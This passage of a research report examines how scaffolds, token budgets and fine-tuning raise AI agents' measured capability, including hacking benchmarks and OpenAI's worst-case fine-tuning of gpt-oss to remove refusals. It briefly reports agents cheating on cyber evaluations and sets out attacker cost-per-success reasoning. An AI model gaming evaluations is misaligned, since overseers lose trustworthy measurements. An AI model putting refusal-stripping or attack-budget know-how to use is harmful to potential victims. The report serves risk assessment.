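The last improvement, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anything from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once the developer has fine-tuned the model well, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

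Both gains may have been smaller than they looked. METR had picked tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for its agents, and in some cases it kept a group of tasks only after an agent had solved at least one of them. Differences between agents show up most on tasks chosen this way. The staff also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which could probably have done better than 5%.

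Other limitations, however, suggest that a builder might gain more than METR did. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning, and it didn't train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks. OpenAI had presumably worked less on those than on ordinary questions and programming, so a builder interested in them might have more room to improve the model there.

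Even so, the first result matters for assessing a run in advance. Tests on the base model would have found a sixth of the success rate that the public version achieved in the same scaffold. An assessor who forecasts only what pretraining will produce could similarly underestimate what the released model can do.

### Post-training after reasoning models

This mistake has become more serious since 2024, because developers now do much more after pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in August 2025, estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on tests of graduate-level science and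 of mathematics. Some of this gain comes from reasoning at length at the time of use rather than from the training.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree to limit AI development based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's figures show that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, the successor to o1, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based only on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

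Large gains from post-training are also no longer necessarily cheap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes OpenAI as focusing on scaling up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5, and the company used less training compute in total than for GPT-4.5. Many outsiders could not afford to reproduce such gains, but the developer's own staff normally plan for them, so an assessor should count them from the start.

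### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

By 2026 companies had put years of work into scaffolds for programming. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, each designed for the company's own models. METR measures most time horizons with two simpler scaffolds, and some readers suspected that this made its results too low.

In February 2026 METR reported a test of this suspicion. It compared Claude Code with METR's ReAct scaffold, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Codex with METR's Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5 in both. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe prompts one copy of the model for strategic advice, several copies to propose actions and others to rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action.

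METR used the bootstrap to estimate how far luck could explain the results. It repeatedly drew tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, and noisy data can cause two scaffolds to split the samples evenly. But if Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds had doubled or tripled the time horizon, METR would probably have seen some sign of it. The comparison was also fairly demanding, because preliminary measurements suggested that, of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5.

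METR looked for technical explanations and rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the result. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had adapted to its own scaffold, but doubted that this model would more than double the time horizon. METR also thought that extra prompts not to give up early might moderately improve performance with both commercial scaffolds.

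The result could be partly explained by the fact that Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who checks in occasionally, while METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more if the user wanted it, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

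Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, studied the same question with more models and a better control. They ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source product with a similar range of tools) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command line. The tasks came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. They also reran agents with nothing changed to measure how much the results varied by chance.

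Changing the scaffold typically reversed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, from success to failure or the reverse. Rerunning the same agent also reversed 13%, while changing the model reversed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. With Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks depending on the run, mini-SWE-agent solved 37, and OpenCode solved 38.

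Two Chinese models were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han would also often miss a gap of less than 5 points with a single run per scaffold, even with 445 tasks. But in both their results and METR's, an elaborate commercial scaffold usually adds little to a simple one that works properly, at least for current models on ordinary programming work.

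### Larger differences on general tasks

Starace (2026) got a very different result in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that a general assistant answers by searching the web, reading files and working through several steps. Starace compared three scaffolds on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second split the model into three roles, with a planner that divided up the task, an actor that carried out the parts, and a rater that checked progress and could ask for changes. The third had the model write a complete plan before it had any tools, then gave the plan to a fresh copy of the model to carry out. Starace registered the predictions in advance, including one that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models.

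The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A software fault interrupted many runs with Anthropic's models. The first two columns of numbers leave out the affected runs, and the last counts them as failures.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 with faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
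| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap was for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest model in the study, which answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles. The gap shrank steadily from Haiku, the weakest Claude model, to Opus on Level 1, but not on Level 2. Starace therefore rejected the prediction that scaffolds generally matter less as models improve.

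Some or even most of the 28 points could come from differences in the scaffolds' tools rather than from better planning. Starace gave the two more structured scaffolds web search and a text editor. The ReAct loop, which came from a standard software package, had a web browser and no editor. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, and in Starace's statistical model, which covers both levels, they helped Opus by almost the same amount.

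The comparison between these two scaffolds is fairer, and it still shows differences. On Level 2, Gemini answered 86% of the questions correctly when it wrote a full plan first and 75% with the three roles. On Level 1, Haiku got only 23% right with the full plan, much worse than with the three roles. So how the work is organised matters for some models, but these results don't support a 28-point difference from organisation alone.

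The software fault adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's API sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's own published software could not read, mostly in runs with the structured scaffolds. Counting these runs as failures cuts the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. This penalizes the scaffolds for an error they did not cause, but excluding the runs may remove a particular kind of question, because the fault occurred when the agent was fetching web pages. The true gap for these tools and models may well lie between the two figures.

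*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer service, on much less data. It reports results for three models in four scaffolds on *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. The choice of scaffold changed the success rate by up to 27 points, and a ReAct scaffold was the worst for all three models. But each agent had only 15 tasks, and no single comparison was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated one of the tests without changing anything, its score rose from 73% to 87%.

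### Why the results differ

Some of the largest differences come from comparing a badly fitted scaffold with a competent one. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold, to 350 programming tasks in two ways, with the same model, GLM 5.1. With the first connection, the model had to write out its changes in a strict format, and a wrong line number or a missing line break could make the whole answer unusable. The test program could not apply 69% of the answers, and the success rate was 19%. With the second, the model edited the files directly and the test program worked out the changes, which raised the success rate to 71%.

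That is a gain of 52 points without any improvement in the model's ability to program. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B also seem to have a simple cause. The model's responses sometimes reached a length limit, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, as Claude Code did. In METR's 2024 experiment, two well-known public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of nearly 48 points for a single model on a small set of programming tasks. Such differences don't show how much one good builder would gain over another unless we know whether the weaker scaffold was working properly.

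Zheng and colleagues then compared seven properly connected scaffolds, with three runs of each. The best and worst were 10 points apart with GLM 5.1 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models. The scaffold GenericAgent came last every time. Without it and a modified version of it, the ranges fall to about 4, 6 and 10 points. These differences are real but much smaller than the one caused by the bad connection.

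How much a scaffold adds also depends on the type of task. To repair a program, a model needs to read files, change them and run tests, all of which it can do from a command line. Further tools may save effort without making anything new possible. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another, and Claude Opus 5 solved within one task of its usual number each time. But an agent may be unable to answer a question about a web page if its only browser keeps failing. This would explain why scaffolds made more difference on GAIA, though nobody has yet run the same scaffolds with the same tools on both kinds of task.

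Models also differ in how much they gain from a given scaffold. The three-role scaffold had a clear advantage over ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent the ranking of models is when the scaffold changes. On its scale, 1 means the ranking stays the same and 0 means one scaffold's ranking gives no information about another's. The estimates range from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark. The individual figures are rough because many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, but they give little reason to expect one scaffold to be best for every model.

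Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. If these differences persist across runs, a builder could do better than any single scaffold by choosing a suitable one for each task. Liu and Han looked for persistent differences with two of their models and found none. Two scaffolds disagreed in both runs on twelve tasks. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five of them, and the successful scaffold changed on the other seven. The highest score among several scaffolds can therefore easily be due to luck, so an evaluator should run the best scaffold again on new tasks.

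Finally, developers now train models to do some of what scaffolds used to make them do. In 2022, people had to prompt PaLM to reason step by step, but models now learn to do so in training. Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this explanation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports success rates from 34% to 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, it reports 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in a far more elaborate scaffold.

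There may be limits to what a model can absorb in this way. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained to reproduce what a model of the same size could do with a scaffold always remained worse than the scaffolded model. Larger models, simpler scaffolds and longer written reasoning narrowed the gap or closed it. The paper also gives a theoretical reason, which is that a scaffold that searches through many possibilities can carry out more successive steps than a model can fit into a short answer. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no amount of training will remove that limit, though letting the model write more may.

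If models learn in training to do what scaffolds once did for them, that could also help explain Starace's results. Starace had planned to let the models reason at length but switched this off to save money, so the structured scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would normally have done themselves. Liu and Han found a hint of the same effect when they switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model. Its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 or 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, this could be chance, but Starace's comparison would be worth repeating with reasoning switched on and the same tools in every scaffold.

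Almost all of these scaffolds were general-purpose, whereas a determined builder would adapt one to a specific job. Zheng and colleagues tested a modest version of this by having an AI model repeatedly rewrite GenericAgent, using feedback from the same tasks they then scored it on. Even with that unfair advantage, it gained only 3 to 7 points and stayed behind the best general-purpose scaffold with all three models. But they had started from the weakest scaffold. A group like the criminals in the Heron example would start from the best one available and could spend a year adapting it to hospital networks.

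## How much depends on what an agent may spend on a task

A builder can also make an agent more capable by letting it work for longer, without changing its scaffold. With 2 million tokens, an agent attacking a practice network may have time to map the machines and try one way in. With 50 million, it can give up on that route and try several others.

An agent's capability is therefore a curve. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) treats the score as a function s(x) of the expenditure x, which can be in dollars, tokens or time. Evaluators often draw the curve from runs with a high token limit. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a limit of 50 million tokens. It succeeds after 1, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and fails once. To find the success rate at a lower limit, an evaluator can count any success that took more tokens than that limit as a failure. The success rate is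 then 40% at 2.5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, compared with 80% at the full 50 million.

Stopping the test at 2.5 million tokens would have given a score of 40%. That score is correct for that budget, but it is only a lower bound on what the same agent can do with more tokens. The same is true of any score taken while the curve is still rising. Once the curve is flat, more tokens probably won't help that agent much, although a better scaffold or fine-tuning still might.

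METR warns that cutting long runs short is not quite the same as giving the agent a small budget, since anyone who expects to work for a day will plan differently from someone who expects to work for a week. A curve drawn from shortened runs may therefore be too low at small budgets.

The spending limit in the definition of reachable capability has to cover running the agent as well as building it.

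### Where more tokens helped

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured these curves at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, both cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused data AISI had already collected.

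All six models in the main experiment worked in the same simple ReAct loop, with three changes from the usual tests. They could use far more tokens. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier steps with a summary so that it could continue past the limit of its context window. And after submitting an answer, an agent could keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. In half the runs the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest it learned only that its answer had been saved.

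The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the largest in the study. The gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
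| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks look small because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the highest budget, which the study defines as gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The FrontierMath figures are rough because the test had only 12 problems, so each solution counts for about 8 points.

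HealthBench is the clear case of a plateau, with every model's score levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools, and a second model marked their answers against checklists written by doctors. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or attempting a break-in, and a model can't test medical advice like that. But McFadyen and colleagues don't rule out that the scaffold or the marking caused the plateau.

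Spending may also matter less in some kinds of security work than in others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents succeeded more often on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, when they could spend more. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as agents with DeepSeek's models. This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show whether Opus would have gained from a larger budget.

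Newer models generally reached higher scores at the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attributed this mainly to the newer models' ability to solve harder tasks and to solve them more consistently. The newer models did not always need fewer tokens. A low limit can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and an evaluator who keeps the limit fixed to make models comparable may underestimate how much they have improved.

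### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent with 50 million tokens can make one long attempt or ten attempts of 5 million each. A long attempt lets it build on what it has learned, while short ones let it start afresh, which is useful if it tends to commit to a bad plan early on.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, and by about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the last three benchmarks, ten attempts did better than one only near the top of the budget range, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten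 short attempts than with one long one.

HealthBench had the largest gain, from 50% to 78%, but this figure is doubtful because the model that marked the answers was often far too generous or far too harsh. When a method needs only one success in ten attempts, generous marks raise the score more than harsh ones lower it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that would be true of an average, not of this method.

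Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied the same choice on problems with no perfect answer, such as packing shapes together efficiently. They gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens per session and compared their progress with the results of repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best attempt. With fresh starts, a side that makes ten independent attempts beats a side that makes one 10 times out of 11, because each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best.

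The agents improved faster than this at first, but more slowly later. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent settles on an approach early and becomes less and less able to abandon it. On one packing problem, after the model Kimi K2.7 had used 38 million tokens, starting again became a better use of tokens than continuing. This implied that a budget of 100 million tokens was best split into three sessions. In the trial, three sessions did better than one or ten. Their ratings imply that three would beat one about 82% of the time and ten about 89% of the time.

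So a flat curve for one long attempt doesn't show the most an agent could do with the money. The flattening also isn't inevitable on such problems. In four programming contests that Liu and colleagues recreated for agents, the agents made their largest gains early, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days.

### Hacking tests with larger budgets

AISI has studied the effect of budgets most closely in cybersecurity. Its main set of tasks is capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, reported that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of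 percentage points.

The institute also built a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. No model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. By May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

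Larger budgets also lengthen an agent's time horizon. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on the capture-the-flag tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. This gap has been growing because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so in the time the horizon doubles at 2.5 million tokens, it would roughly triple at 50 million (2^1.6 ≈ 3).

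The 14-hour estimate may be unreliable. In May, the longest task in the set took a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task tested. AISI also said in May that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. In July it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes may not be genuine.

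Lyptus Research found a similar effect on hacking tasks. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder.

### Human time and the tokens needed

AISI looked for the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved each task, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It found that this number grows with the time a skilled human needs, according to a power law:

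tokens needed = c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and b is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

One can use this law to check how much the time horizon depends on the budget. The following calculation uses AISI's figures, but AISI does not make it. If tokens were the only thing stopping an agent from completing longer tasks, multiplying its budget by 20 would multiply its time horizon by 20^(1/b), which is 20 if b is 1 and about 72 if b is 0.7. A horizon of 2 hours would grow to between 40 and 144 hours. AISI estimates that it would grow to 14 hours, a sevenfold rise.

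One explanation is that agents fail at long tasks for other reasons. They may lack knowledge they need, or make an early mistake they never discover. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the law describes the least that any agent spends to succeed, while an 80% time horizon requires one agent to succeed reliably. And a set of tasks whose longest takes 12 hours could hardly reveal a horizon of 40 hours.

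The exponent is also uncertain. AISI has yet to publish the full analysis, and its examples do not fit an exponent of 1 or less. It says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. With an exponent of 1 or less, 40 hours of work should need at most 2,400 times as many tokens as one minute. The increase from thousands to billions is at least 100,000 times, which would take an exponent of about 1.5. A twentyfold budget would then extend the time horizon about sevenfold, which is what AISI found. The Last Ones fits the smaller exponents better, since 30 million tokens were enough for an attack that AISI estimates in different places at 14 or 20 hours of human work. The calculation therefore gives some reason to suspect that agents face limits other than their budgets, but it is not strong evidence.

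Human time is also a poor guide to the budget for any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with the tokens that agents used on 500 programming tasks. Of the tasks rated at more than an hour, 11% took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. An evaluator can use the power law to predict that a ten-hour task will probably need far more tokens than a ten-minute one, but would be unwise to set a task's limit at exactly the number it predicts.

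### Help that a real user may not have

An agent that learns whether its answer is right knows when to stop and when to try something else, but someone who asks it an unsolved question can't give it this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with it and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks in the main experiment.

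Even the runs without feedback gave the agents some help, because an agent received credit if any of its answers was right, including one that it later replaced with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. Parallel attempts have the same problem, since ten answers are of limited use to someone who can't tell which is correct. In a small trial, using a model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

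AISI collected all the cyber data with feedback, so nobody knows how much lower those curves would be without it. The difference is probably smaller than for exam questions, because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, for instance by trying a stolen password. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider feedback most realistic where the result can be checked outside the model, such as by running a program.

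The tests are easier than real attacks in another way, because a failed attempt only uses up tokens. AISI describes its practice networks as small and undefended. On a defended network, an agent that uses 50 million tokens trying one route after another may set off an alarm long before it succeeds. The gains from larger budgets probably apply better to searching for flaws in a copy of software, which an attacker can do in private, than to breaking into a live network.

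### Who can afford the top of the curve

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates $3,000 to $5,000 for a single run of 100 million tokens with GPT-5.5 or Claude Mythos. Those models are expensive, but the estimate also assumes the same high price for every token. Providers usually charge far less for text they have already processed, such as the record that a scaffold sends back at every step. In one of Liu and colleagues' Kimi sessions, only about 3 million of the 100 million tokens were new.

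At AISI's prices, the casual user in the Heron example, who has $200, could pay for at least three runs of 50 million tokens, so the cost of computing is not the main thing holding this user back. Money matters more to someone who wants to attack many targets. A thousand runs could cost up to $60,000, or up to $6,000 if prices fell to a tenth.

An attacker would not necessarily choose the largest budget. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $1 attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a $10 attempt 40% of the time, and a $60 attempt 50% of the time. The costs per success are $50, $25 and $120, so a criminal with many possible victims would choose the $10 budget. A criminal targeting one particular hospital might pay for the $60 attempt. An assessor therefore needs to know which kind of attacker to plan for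 before deciding which budget to use when judging the risk.

As token prices fall, the same budget buys more tokens, which can raise an agent's success rate. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points, someone who could afford only 2 million tokens would go from 5% to about 23% after prices fell to a tenth of their earlier level.

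The newest capabilities may still remain expensive. METR quotes research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time while the best available performance becomes more expensive. In one test that AISI describes, a recent model used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software from scratch and made progress that earlier models could not. Few people may pay for such runs at first. To judge what a criminal group could do a year after a theft, an assessor should therefore estimate the group's token budget from the prices expected by then, not the prices when the model was tested.

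## What outsiders can add by fine-tuning

Attackers with only ordinary API access to a model can choose the prompts, the scaffold and the token budget, but they can't change the weights. If they have the weights, they can also train the model further, on any data and for as long as they can pay, so an assessor has to consider more possible agents.

A fine-tuning service gives customers an intermediate level of access. The customer uploads training examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy through the API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because harmful fine-tuning has worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as on the open-weight Llama 2. This evidence is a good reason to count fine-tuned agents for closed models too. But the developer can still limit what customers do. METR,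 for example, could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4.

Publishing the weights also lets one skilled builder modify the model for everyone else. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's protections, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and the main worry is highly motivated attackers. But anyone who makes a modified copy can share it, a risk that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes. An assessor should therefore assume that even a casual user can use the best fine-tuned version that somebody is likely to share. The same framework notes that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, which limits their misuse mostly to well-resourced groups.

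### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model can run on a single high-end chip. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make the larger model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with expertise in machine learning, good reinforcement learning tools, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then acted as this adversary, using the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, one trained for biology and one trained for hacking. They did not train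 a version for AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was too far below the danger level for some extra fine-tuning to matter.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", a danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

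For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist questions and taught it to search the web while it reasoned. The table shows its results on four tests after this training. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
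| Obscure practical knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |

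The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, so part of the fine-tuned model's gain on those questions came from no longer refusing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The one-point lead over o3 means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the released version and shows o3 ahead on the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts o3's lead at 1.2 points.

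Fine-tuning added much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder, professional-level ones, allowing 12 attempts at each. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but within the margin of error, and scored 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks where an agent had to chain several steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

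Wallace and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the biology model had improved mainly because it stopped refusing and had web access, but the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and its web searches were useful only 4% of the time. Second, most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills. The researchers also tried training it on successful runs by a stronger model and having it choose among several possible actions at each step. None of these methods added more than four points.

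Extra attempts did help with hacking, but slowly. The researchers fitted their results to the formula

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α measures how much each further attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones, because the agent keeps failing in the same ways. From the fitted curve, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. They considered this feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws, but a deterrent for anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Even at AISI's average of $10 a run, 367 attempts would cost less than $4,000, which is very little for an adversary with a million dollars.

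### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after fine-tuning. OpenAI then released both models. It argued from absolute risk, because the fine-tuned model fell short of High, and from marginal risk, because on most of the biology tests some open-weight model already scored close to the fine-tuned model.

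Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. But that seems at least as good a reason to care about absolute risk, since if open-weight models as a group become dangerous, nobody can withdraw any of them, however little risk each one added.

The marginal argument also became stronger during the assessment without any change to gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

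OpenAI compared its best fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rivals that it had neither fine-tuned nor given the same tools. This overstates how much gpt-oss added, since an attacker could have fine-tuned Kimi K2 instead. The argument that gpt-oss added little marginal risk is therefore stronger than it looks. But the study gives no worst-case estimate for the rivals, so an assessor can't use it to learn how dangerous the best open-weight agent already was.

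Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk too, because small increases add up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that a release can narrow the gap between rich and poor actors while raising total dangerous capability. Comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed one does not count the new users who gain access. The paper therefore lists these users among the minimum evidence for a release decision, alongside malicious fine-tuning results and the substitutes available to each kind of actor.

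The absolute argument depends on how far below High the fine-tuned model was. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends more cautious limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, since monitoring and restricted access can reduce the risk from a closed model. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI left that extra margin. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release and asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

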